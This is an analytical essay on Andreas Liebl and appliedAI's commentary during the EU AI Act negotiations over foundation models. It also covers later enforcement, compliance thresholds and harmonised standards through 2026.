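# Andreas Liebl on regulating foundation models in the EU AI Act and on European competitiveness

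## Who Andreas Liebl is and what the AI Act negotiators disagreed about

Andreas Liebl founded and runs appliedAI, a Munich organisation that helps companies adopt artificial intelligence. In 2023 and early 2024, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, he commented publicly on how the law would affect European firms. He was concerned with whether those firms could still compete, whether they could know in advance which rules applied to their products (legal certainty), and whether Europe could use and shape AI without depending on foreign suppliers or governments (AI sovereignty). The negotiators disagreed most about foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Liebl said little about these models, and statements by his colleagues or by industry associations are not evidence of his own view.

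### Liebl and appliedAI

According to his biography from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, Liebl earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich, worked for the consultancy McKinsey and became a managing director of UnternehmerTUM, a Munich centre for start-ups and innovation. appliedAI says it was founded in 2017 as part of UnternehmerTUM. It launched publicly in April 2018 with 26 partners, including Google, NVIDIA, Allianz, Linde, SAP and Siemens. UnternehmerTUM (2018) described it as an "open, non-profit and neutral platform" for start-ups, established companies and technology suppliers.

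The structure has since become more commercial. In July 2022 appliedAI separated legally from UnternehmerTUM and became a joint venture between UnternehmerTUM and IPAI, the Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence in Heilbronn. The separation created the appliedAI Initiative, a company that serves other companies, and its non-profit subsidiary, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, which offers courses, research and free guidance. Liebl is a managing director of both. A Heilbronn foundation, the KI-Stiftung, supports the Institute.

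IPAI has both public and private origins. Fraunhofer IAO's *Scientific support for the development of the Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence (IPAI)* describes how Heilbronn won a competition in which the state of Baden-Württemberg offered up to €50 million in seed funding for an AI park. The news site Munich Startup names the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, not IPAI, as UnternehmerTUM's partner in the joint venture. The foundation is named after the owner of the Schwarz Group, the retail company that owns Lidl.

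Most of appliedAI's customers buy AI or build products on other people's models. The organisation counted more than 250 companies as customers in 2026, including 23 of the 40 in Germany's DAX share index, according to *Companion Partnership*, its page for prospective members. Membership includes working groups on AI governance and training in how to classify a system under the AI Act's risk categories; an employee of Roche Diagnostics describes working through six real cases.

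Several of these ties matter for interpreting Liebl's commentary, and they do not all favour the same position. The most direct link to the foundation model dispute is through IPAI in Heilbronn, a co-owner of Liebl's organisation. On 6 November 2023 Aleph Alpha (2023), then Germany's best-known developer of foundation models, announced a funding round of more than 500 million US dollars led by IPAI, Bosch Ventures and the companies of the Schwarz Group. SAP, one of appliedAI's launch partners, also invested. Three days later, the negotiations broke down over new duties that Aleph Alpha stood to bear. Rolf Schumann, whom Aleph Alpha's announcement quotes as co-head of Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's technology arm, is also listed on the appliedAI Institute for Europe's advisory board in the Institute's *Legal notice* (undated).

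His customers' interests were more mixed. A downstream company, which builds on another firm's model, gains when the law obliges the model's developer to hand over information, but loses if the same duties make models more expensive or keep them off the European market. Google and NVIDIA, as partners, had a stake in how Europe treated American suppliers. An organisation that trains companies in the AI Act also benefits from the Act's existence, and perhaps from its complexity. Liebl's view of what "European companies" needed therefore came from a particular group of them, weighted towards large German industrial firms, though none of this shows that a backer shaped what he said.

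### Why foundation models did not fit the law

A foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is a large AI model that has been trained on broad data and that its developer or others can adapt to many tasks. In *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, the lawyers Kohn and van Neerven (2023) distinguish the model from a general-purpose AI system such as ChatGPT, which someone builds by adding ordinary software and a user interface to a model.

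In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Act that regulated AI systems according to their use. The proposal banned a few practices outright, put strict duties on high-risk systems (those for hiring or medical devices, for example), required some transparency from chatbots and left most other software alone. A foundation model, however, has no particular use until somebody gives it one.

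Suppose a company builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of GPT-4. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the company must vouch for the quality of the training data and document how the system works. But OpenAI trained the model, and the company may be unable to find out what data went into it. Lawmakers can make the company that chose the use responsible for all of these obligations, or shift some of them to the developer. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, compares the model to a wholesale component in telecommunications and describes how some commentators wanted rules only for finished products, while others wanted them for the entire production chain.

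### The proposals, from 2021 to December 2023

The Commission's 2021 text did not mention such models, so it followed the product view by default. Later that year Slovenia, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council (the body of member state governments), made this explicit in the draft. General-purpose AI would fall under the Act only when someone sold or used it for a specific application that the Act covered. Under both texts, the company with the hiring tool had all the obligations, because the model's developer had none for the model itself.

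France reversed this during its presidency in 2022. Its draft put certain duties on general-purpose AI that could serve as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The Czech presidency then proposed that such AI should meet all the high-risk duties, and the Council adopted its position in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release. Kohn and van Neerven stress the full set of duties in that position, whereas Genna describes a lighter framework that could become stricter after an analysis by the Commission. These accounts are compatible because the Council left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk duties would apply. Under either account, developers would have had duties because of how their customers might use their AI.

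In its position of June 2023, the European Parliament brought the term "foundation model" into the legal text for the first time. A new Article 28b would have given every provider of such a model, from a small European laboratory to OpenAI, the same duties regardless of the eventual product's use and risk category. These included reducing foreseeable risks, checking training data, writing technical documentation and registering the model in an EU database.

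Parliament, Council and Commission negotiated over these positions in the trilogue, the closed talks in which they agree the text of a law. On 24 October 2023 the negotiators moved towards tiered rules, and Parliament gave up its uniform ones. Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a draft on 5 November. According to Kohn and van Neerven, the draft required all providers of foundation models to document what their models could and could not do and prove that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. A provider that licensed a general-purpose system to customers with high-risk uses would have to name the possible high-risk uses and supply the information those customers needed to comply themselves.

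The draft left open which models counted as the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to define them within 18 months of the Act's start, while Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself. The heavier duties would have fallen mainly on American companies.

On 9 November, in a technical working group of the Council, Germany, France and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, after pressure from domestic developers such as Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Mistral. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Less than a year earlier, the Council had agreed to put duties on general-purpose AI. The three governments then published a joint paper proposing what they called mandatory self-regulation. There would be one category of foundation model, and developers would follow a code of conduct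 instead of statutory duties backed by sanctions. Companies that used the models in high-risk products would still have had to meet all the Act's requirements for those products.

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It kept two tiers but with lighter requirements, and it replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" (GPAI model), the term used in the final Act. Every provider would publish a "model card" describing how its model worked. Providers of models with systemic risk, identified at first by the computing power used to train them, would accept extra monitoring. Non-binding codes of practice would show companies how to comply, and the text did not mention penalties for those that failed to.

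The final trilogue opened on 6 December 2023, and the negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. Parliament got binding duties for all GPAI models, enforceable by fines. The agreement kept the two tiers and the codes of practice, but the codes became a way for providers to show that they meet their legal duties, a much smaller role than Germany, France and Italy had wanted. Some governments remained unhappy with the result until the member states approved the text in February 2024.

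### What the Act requires of model providers

Every provider of a GPAI model must draw up technical documentation for the authorities and give the companies that build on the model enough information to understand it. It must also adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Guidelines from 2025 indicate that this tier covers models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train, according to the notice reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

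Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk owe four further things, which Genna lists from Article 55:

- They evaluate the model by standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- They assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
- They record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI.
- They protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

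The law presumes that a model belongs in this upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for the lower tier. The presumption can be challenged, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Genna finds the underlying definition close to circular, because systemic risk is the risk specific to models with "high-impact capabilities", and a model has those if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. He concludes that the Commission could conduct industrial policy by choosing which models to designate. The threshold is the clearest part of the test for a company trying to plan ahead, but the Commission can change it.

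Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to supply the technical documentation unless the model carries systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Genna notes that a loose community of volunteers may have produced the model, which makes it unclear who has to comply.

### Dates and enforcement as of late 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for GPAI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. EUbusiness reported that providers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not penalise providers during the first year of these duties. Since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office has been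 able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The office has started to use these powers. On 24 August 2026 it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those in the upper tier, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for downstream companies to report model providers that break the rules, which matters to firms like appliedAI's customers. The office has modest capacity. A Commission official quoted in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, said it had 145 staff, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. Amazon, Anthropic,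 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral have signed the voluntary code of practice for GPAI models, but Meta has not.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, changed much less for model providers than for everybody else. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the Omnibus did not suspend or defer the GPAI duties. In the articles on GPAI models, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrites only a paragraph on codes of practice. The Commission must now publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate, and can no longer give a code general validity across the EU by formally approving it. The Omnibus also widens the AI Office's supervision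 of AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model.

The Omnibus left the 10^25 threshold unchanged, though hardly anyone defends the number now. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed in 2025 for a higher one to ease the burden on their own firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold alone, by delegated act, but had not committed to doing so by April 2026. That month, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it within months.

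## Would rules on foundation models hurt European AI companies?

Liebl's most detailed evidence on how the AI Act would affect European companies is a survey from December 2022, which mostly concerns firms that might sell high-risk products. Aleph Alpha, its founder and trade associations later argued against rules on foundation models. Their argument concerns a much smaller group, the developers of those models.

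### What start-ups and investors expected in 2022

Liebl wrote *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) with Till Klein, who led appliedAI's work on trustworthy AI. They gathered answers from 113 AI start-ups in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden between mid-October and mid-November 2022. Fifteen venture capital firms answered a separate questionnaire in November and early December. AI associations and initiatives from the same six countries contributed, which suggests that many of the start-ups came from their networks.

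The start-ups said which risk class their main product would fall into, how difficult they would find each duty for high-risk systems, what compliance would cost them and how they would respond. The investors said whether the Act would change the competitiveness of European start-ups and whether they would move their money elsewhere.

The companies classified 33–50% of their systems as high-risk. The Commission had assumed 5–15%, an estimate it used to counter criticism that it was overregulating a young market, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. Of the start-ups, 51% expected the Act to slow their AI development, while about 16% expected it to help their business. Liebl and Klein put the share considering leaving the EU or giving up AI at 16% in their summary but at about 12% in the body of the report. Among investors, 73% expected European AI start-ups to become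 less competitive, which corresponds to 11 of 15 firms, although the chart lists only 14 answers.

Forty-five percent of the start-ups said their system qualified as general-purpose AI, but the definition they used was very broad. It covered any system with generally applicable functions such as speech recognition, translation or pattern detection, so a small company with a transcription tool could fall into the same category as OpenAI. The final Act's duties for general-purpose AI models apply to far fewer firms, and most of that 45% would probably have no duties as model providers. Klein said regulating general-purpose AI was "a reasonable idea", since most large models came from outside the EU, but he objected that the Commission had never assessed the effects.

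Liebl and Klein recommended narrowing the high-risk criteria to bring the share of AI systems classed as high-risk closer to the Commission's figure of 5–15%. They also asked lawmakers to prevent bottlenecks in third-party assessments, make regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) attractive and reduce the cost of compliance. They wanted lawmakers to keep in mind that start-ups also provide general-purpose AI. They did not ask for an exemption for large models.

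A survey like this is good evidence of what companies believed, but much weaker evidence of what the law would do. The organisers wanted to change the draft and complained in their foreword of a "strong imbalance" in the debate. The respondents stood to gain from lighter rules. They were also judging a Council draft that negotiators later changed, and the start-ups answered before ChatGPT came out.

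The questionnaires may have influenced some answers. Start-ups read the Commission's estimate of €193,000 to €330,050 for a company of 50 people before giving their own, so it means little that half of their estimates fell roughly within that range. Before judging the effect on competitiveness, investors read that about 38% of start-ups expected to be high-risk and another 17% might be. The option labelled "neutral" in the start-ups' questionnaire stated that the costs of compliance outweighed the benefits.

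Liebl and Klein acknowledge that they reached only part of the market and did not control for how well respondents knew the Act. One count put the market at 1,600 AI start-ups across Europe in 2019. About a third of the start-ups they reached had not looked into the Act beforehand. The high-risk share is probably the most useful result, because it concerns products that the companies were already working on, but founders may have misread the legal annex, which could make the share too high or too low.

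### Liebl's own statements on foundation models

Liebl's signed comments in the survey concern the number of high-risk cases, the lack of standards and tools, and the support start-ups wanted. In 2023 he also discussed the Act on at least two podcasts. He and Klein talked about regulation and large language models on *The legeslative lasagne* [sic] shortly before the European Parliament took a position. Human&AI's interview *Towards Trustworthy AI with the EU AI Act* (2023) covered how competitive European AI was and whether the Act could become a strategic advantage. Neither episode's published description mentions Aleph Alpha or Mistral.

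Liebl is not known to have named either company in 2023 or early 2024, or to have said whether he preferred tiered duties or the mandatory self-regulation that Germany, France and Italy proposed. The arguments below come from other people and organisations.

### Do fixed costs favour American developers?

Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's founder, made the competitiveness argument to the German parliament in May 2023. In outline, it runs as follows:

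1. Some costs of compliance are fixed, so a developer pays them whatever its size.
2. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small developer's budget.
3. European developers are much smaller than their American competitors.
4. Rules on foundation models therefore favour the American companies.

In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, his written statement for the hearing, Andrulis objected in particular to the duty in the Parliament's draft to reduce foreseeable risks, including those to health, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. A small company would have had to hire or buy in expertise on all of these subjects. He argued that large foreign companies had enough lawyers to meet such demands and, if necessary, contest them in court. He added that customers were already anticipating the rules in contract negotiations, which raised his costs before the Act existed.

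Part of the cost is plausibly fixed. The Commission's estimate for high-risk products, which Liebl and Klein reproduced, is consistent with this. The range shown to the start-ups was for a company without a quality management system, while a company that already had one would pay €159,000 to €202,000. Large manufacturers are more likely to have such a system. But these figures are for high-risk products. Andrulis gave no estimate for models and said the costs were unforeseeable.

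Nobody disputed the difference in size. Andrulis put Aleph Alpha's funding at €28 million, three orders of magnitude below OpenAI's. This supports his premise, but it also suggests that compliance was a small part of the problem. The Commission's highest estimate of the compliance cost for one high-risk product is about 1.2% of €28 million. Without that cost, Aleph Alpha would still have had roughly a thousandth of OpenAI's capital.

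The closest thing to an estimate of compliance costs for models comes from the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023), in *What's Missing from the EU AI Act*. Citing a new study, he wrote that compliance would add up to roughly 1% of total development costs for an advanced model trained with 10^24 operations, which Mistral and Aleph Alpha could and should pay. Hacker wanted stricter rules than the Act contains, and the estimate applies to only one scale of model. If the compliance cost were fixed, it would be roughly 10% of development costs for a model that cost a tenth as much to develop. The estimate is therefore better evidence against harm to companies with Mistral's ambitions than against harm to the smallest laboratories.

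The tiers in the final Act do more to protect smaller developers. Take a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the model. The total is

70 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 × 6 = 8.4 × 10^23 operations,

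or about a twelfth of the 10^25 threshold. The developer would owe only the lower tier's duties. To cross the threshold with a model of the same size, it would need about 24 trillion tokens.

In December 2023, as far as Hacker knew, only GPT-4, perhaps Gemini and one or two other models were above the threshold. So the most expensive duties fell on the largest developers, the opposite of the argument's prediction. An opinion piece, Table.Media's *Base model regulation in the AI Act* (2023), similarly concluded that the two tiers benefited European start-ups and did not harm Aleph Alpha. The argument was much stronger against the Parliament's draft of June 2023, which imposed the same duties on everyone. It also becomes somewhat stronger when a European developer grows past the threshold while its American competitors are still many times larger.

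Aleph Alpha still opposed the threshold. The European AI Forum issued *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* on 24 October 2023 with Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. The signatories said they did not object to tiers as such, but they rejected computing power as the criterion because it did not determine risk, would need constant updating and would be easy to circumvent. They also warned that the new requirements would significantly increase operating costs and delay market entry, but gave no figures.

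Their prediction about updating has held up well, since the threshold looked outdated by 2026. They went too far in claiming that computing power had no correlation with capabilities beyond a model's size, because more training generally does produce more capable models. Computing power is still an imperfect measure, however. Hacker gave the example of Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, which matched or beat the larger GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks.

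The signatories proposed sorting models by openness instead. Every developer would have to document its model and carry out internal red-teaming (adversarial testing by its own staff). Developers that published their model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no other duties. Developers of closed models would also need outside testers approved by the AI Office, a system for reducing risks, and independent audits after release. These requirements would have imposed substantial fixed costs on any small company that kept its model closed. It is unclear how many would have kept their models closed, because the proposal let "open" developers withhold trade secrets. The proposal does show that Aleph Alpha was prepared to accept binding duties two weeks before Germany, France and Italy opposed them.

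### Who pays if developers have no duties?

The competitiveness argument leaves out the European companies that buy models. The German AI Association (2023), which had contributed to Liebl and Klein's survey, had more than 400 members, including both companies that develop models and companies that buy them. Its statement of 30 November 2023 supported the three governments in several respects. It wanted the Act to focus on high-risk applications, opposed a tier for systemic risk, and feared that prohibitive costs or forced disclosure of trade secrets would disadvantage European developers.

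But it also argued that downstream companies, many of them small, could not carry the burden alone. If the company with the hiring tool receives no proper documentation of the model's capabilities, it must pay for its own tests, which it may not be able to run, and it is liable for failures it had no way to anticipate. Some companies in that position will decide not to use the technology.

The association expected European developers to suffer as well. They would lose customers, and the remaining customers would prefer suppliers that could promise compensation if using the model led to legal trouble, which only wealthy developers can do. By this argument, an absence of rules could entrench the same American companies that rules supposedly favour. The association did not estimate the size of this effect, so it is hard to weigh against the cost of compliance. It concluded that a clearly defined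 set of developers should meet a clearly defined list of minimum requirements.

Hacker reached a similar conclusion using the law-and-economics concept of the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Correcting a fault once in the model costs less than correcting it in a thousand products. The saving is only partial, since each company still has to test how the model behaves in its own product because some faults appear only there.

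Andrulis conceded part of this in his statement to the Bundestag. He wrote that companies using generative AI in high-risk settings must be able to meet their responsibilities, which requires transparency about the developer's methods. By late 2023, Aleph Alpha and the two associations all accepted that developers should tell their customers something about their models. They still disagreed with the Parliament over how much more developers should have to do and how to decide which developers should do it.

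On this evidence, I think the information duties would benefit European companies as a whole only if regulators keep them cheap for small developers to meet.

### Aleph Alpha and Mistral since the Act

Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed the political agreement four days after the negotiators reached it. It thought the changes would probably prevent overregulation in some areas, but still warned of a competitive disadvantage if Europe was stricter than other regions. Andrulis later called the Act "not horrible" and earlier drafts "much worse" (MLex, *EU's AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*), but he continued to warn about compliance costs.

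The company then stopped competing at the frontier. By July 2025 it had moved to AI products for businesses, including adapting other developers' models, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*. It told the AI Office that it would sign the code's chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on systemic risk, which is relevant only to the upper tier. Where it builds on other developers' models, Aleph Alpha is now a downstream company and stands to gain from the documentation those developers must provide. It still develops small language models for companies and government agencies, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*.

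In April 2026 Aleph Alpha and the Canadian developer Cohere announced plans to combine, and on 16 September they signed an agreement. The new company will keep Cohere's name, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. The companies describe the deal as a merger, but a source told BetaKit that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha (Riehl, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, 2026). The two companies expected to complete the deal by the end of 2026, subject to regulators' approval. The Schwarz Group, already a shareholder in Aleph Alpha, committed €500 million in financing, according to Schwarz Digits' announcement, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026). In it, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive Ilhan Scheer advertised regulatory compliance as one of the company's strengths.

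Aleph Alpha changed its strategy before the duties for GPAI models began to apply in August 2025, so its retreat does not prove that the Act drove it out. Anticipation of the rules may have contributed, as Andrulis said in 2023 that it already was, but the company had more immediate commercial problems. Its revenue in 2023 was below €1 million, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. Deutscher puts its total venture funding at about $126 million, so most of the $500 million round it announced in November 2023 was probably not venture capital.

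Mistral, by contrast, has grown and remains a separate company. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Servan (2026), in *Mistral AI*, gives its 2025 valuation as €11.7 billion. At the time of the 2026 funding round, its website listed Mistral Medium 3.5 and Mistral Small 4 among its latest models. Its investors come from Europe, Asia and North America and include NVIDIA and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. According to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, the company sells models, computing infrastructure and finished products to more than 125 large companies, including Airbus and HSBC. Mistral also signed the EU code of practice, and Bertuzzi mentions no chapters that it left out.

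Mistral's growth rules out the most pessimistic forecasts, such as one investor's prediction to Liebl and Klein that no significant AI would come from the EU if it regulated first. It is weaker evidence of how much the Act hurts AI companies, since Mistral might have grown faster without it, and no evidence about the stricter drafts that never became law. Another investor in the survey, from Germany, saw no trend towards venture capital for large models unless governments contributed. Samsung led Mistral's 2026 round, but the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the co-leaders (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*).

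## Why Liebl wanted the AI Act passed despite his objections

In January 2024 Liebl asked the German government to vote for the AI Act, although about half the start-ups in his own survey had expected it to slow them down. He wanted legal certainty, and thought an imperfect law would harm companies less than further months of not knowing whether there would be a law.

The member states were to decide on 2 February whether to accept the text that negotiators had agreed in December. Germany's vote was in doubt because its digital minister, Volker Wissing, opposed the text. France, Austria and Italy reportedly had reservations too, according to IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*.

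### The argument for an imperfect Act

The appliedAI Initiative and the appliedAI Institute set out their case jointly on 27 January, in appliedAI's *Stellungnahme zum EU AI Act* (2024). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. If Germany abstained, other countries might follow, and the Act could fail.
2. Member states would then write AI laws of their own. Companies selling across Europe would have to comply with several of them, and investment would fall.
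3. The EU could not try again quickly, because of the coming European elections and the formation of a new Commission.
4. Companies were already holding back investment because they did not know whether EU rules would come or in what form. A delay would prolong this.
5. Failure would therefore do more harm than passing the Act.

Only some of these arguments are in Liebl's words. He said the Act would greatly influence innovation in Europe, without saying whether for better or worse, and that having no Act would lead to "even greater uncertainty and restraint in the market". He preferred to focus on implementing the law well rather than go "back to Go", and he also made the point about the elections. His colleague Frauke Goll, who runs the Institute with him, spoke of trust in new technologies and digital sovereignty. The statement also attributes to her the view that failing to pass the Act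 would cause much greater "collateral damage" than adopting it. The warnings about a domino effect and separate national laws are in the unsigned text.

Liebl's quoted words may not be entirely his own. One day earlier, the German AI Association, KI Bundesverband (2024), also wrote of collateral damage, and its sentence about the elections is almost identical to his. The main difference is that the association said a delay "could" cause months of uncertainty, while Liebl said it would. So Liebl's statement is good evidence of the position he backed, but weaker evidence of how he arrived at it.

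The point about timing was sound. The elections took place in June 2024 and the new Commission took office that December, so a failed vote could easily have delayed the Act by a year. The prediction of national laws is plausible, but appliedAI named no government that was preparing one. It also gave no figures for the investment that companies were supposedly holding back.

### Reactions to the deal and the vote of 2 February 2024

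Six weeks earlier, in December 2023, the appliedAI Institute had sounded more confident. In its position paper *The race to compliance started the last weekend*, it told companies that the deal took them "from guessing to knowing" because the exact provisions were now clear. It called the Act "a stable reference" and advised companies to list their AI systems, work out the risk class of each and consider joining the work on technical standards.

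This was premature because the agreed text was not yet available, as KI Bundesverband noted in *EU AI Act* (2023). A version leaked on 22 January, and by 27 January appliedAI found much of the law unclear and wanted rapid clarification. Goll had already been more cautious than the position paper in December. In the accompanying press release, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Wettbewerbsfähiges KI-Ökosystem erfordert enge Zusammenarbeit in Europa* (2023), which does not quote Liebl, she said the Act's effectiveness would depend on harmonised standards, clear enforcement and especially equipping those affected to comply.

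Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association, dismissed the deal as a political "shop-window success" at the expense of business and society (Bitkom 2023). Its main objection was that the deal regulated general-purpose models regardless of their use. But it too demanded legal certainty quickly. On the day of the vote, in Bitkom's *Umsetzung des AI Acts entscheidet über Europas Chancen bei KI* (2024), Susanne Dehmel, a member of its management, said that the Act as it stood would hardly increase legal certainty, since so much depended on how member states interpreted the rules. Bitkom feared that start-ups would have to adapt to 27 different regimes under the Act, the kind of patchwork appliedAI expected if the Act failed.

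The German AI Association's position was closer to Liebl's. It had welcomed the December deal as a step towards legal certainty and a single legal framework, but objected that vague criteria for models with systemic risk would leave developers uncertain.

Two academics with less at stake also disagreed about certainty. At a briefing on 25 January, transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024), Philipp Hacker said that Europe was better off with the text than without it. His reasons differed from appliedAI's. He valued the Act's minimum rules for foundation models and biometric identification, and the flexibility of its codes of practice. Björn Ommer, a computer scientist at LMU Munich, wanted legal certainty but doubted that the Act would provide it with so many details still open. He worried that large firms could afford to deal with the grey areas, while small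 ones would find them too risky.

Wissing gave way on 30 January, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU: Member states unanimously approve AI Act* that Wissing had become isolated and that Germany's support for the text was decisive against France. The member states' ambassadors approved the Act unanimously on 2 February. Economy minister Robert Habeck promised in the German government's announcement (Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action, 2024) to focus on innovation, legal certainty and lean structures when implementing the Act. There is no evidence that appliedAI's statement changed Wissing's mind.

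### Can a law create certainty before its standards exist?

appliedAI called the terms of the Act acceptable but attached six requests to its yes. All six are in the unsigned text. Liebl ran both organisations and presumably agreed with them, but none is in his own words. Nor were they conditions in the strict sense, because appliedAI wanted Germany to vote for the Act whether or not anybody had granted them.

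The most urgent request was for technical standards. Companies were already developing the products they would sell in the next few years, so they needed to know at once what to build. The Act requires a high-risk system, such as the hiring tool from the first section, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but its developer has to know how to measure accuracy and how much is enough. The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. The Commission then checks each standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. After that, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the corresponding legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity"). A company can comply in another way, but then it has to show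 for itself that it meets the requirement.

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, including a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the first citation of a standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The other standards were still in development that month.

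The delay was one reason why the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. Under the original timetable, the developer of the hiring tool would have had to comply from August 2026 without any harmonised standards to follow. It now has until December 2027. The postponement is more of a relief for a company that had waited than for one that had spent money to meet the earlier date. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models by October 2026. It points developers of these models to the code of practice, which does not give them the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards would, as European Parliament Research notes.

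*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), based on interviews with 23 organisations including Mistral, called harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. Later that year, *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reported on 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups and a workshop with 15 participants. Some of the responses support appliedAI's position. The software company SAP said it was easier "to comply with one act than 27". Empion, a recruitment company, had started early on risk analyses, testing and documentation, so the prospect of the law led at least one company to prepare.

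Other answers fit less well with the hope that passing the Act would end the hesitation. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical software company Tiplu, did not know how auditors would examine its products, or which work to do now and which to postpone. Some companies limited or avoided high-risk AI even when they lost business as a result. Customers hesitated to use AI for fear of breaking the rules later, and interviewees also reported that investors were sceptical. Maria Zerhusen, Empion's head of research, complained that firms that took the Act seriously were at a disadvantage because others ignored it while no authorities existed to enforce it.

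These interviews show what kinds of problems companies had, but not how common they were. The researchers chose participants for their variety. The German AI Association, whose board included Kilian in 2023, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks.

Passing the Act ensured there would be EU rules, but the Act did not set out in enough detail what they required for high-risk products. Nearly two years later, some companies were still holding back for the reason appliedAI had given in January 2024. appliedAI's comparison could still be right, since nobody can observe how the same companies would have behaved under a set of national laws or while waiting for a second attempt. The way EU product law works also supports Liebl's position. It normally sets the goals first and leaves the details to standards, so the people drafting the standards needed a final text, which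 they would not have had if the vote had failed.

### What became of the other requests

Because AI develops quickly, appliedAI wanted the AI Office to be able to initiate changes to the rules or make adjustments itself. The Commission, the office's parent body, can already change the threshold for systemic risk on its own, but broader changes, such as the Digital Omnibus it proposed in November 2025, still need the approval of Parliament and Council. The request is also hard to reconcile with the case for legal certainty, since companies can rely less on rules that an office can easily change.

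To catch harm to start-ups early, appliedAI asked for continuous monitoring of start-ups, and for quick, targeted funding if the law had bad effects. The Act has no mechanism for releasing money in this way. In December 2023, speaking for the German AI Association, Kilian had already regretted that the negotiators seemed to have missed the chance to commit the whole EU to funding AI research and development.

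Another request was for a body that would give industry binding interpretations of the Act in less than three months. A developer unsure whether its product was high-risk could then have found out before building it. In the 2025 interviews, companies still complained that they had nobody to ask. An authority can say how it will apply the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can finally decide what the Act means, so the body's answers would have given companies less protection than the word "binding" suggests.

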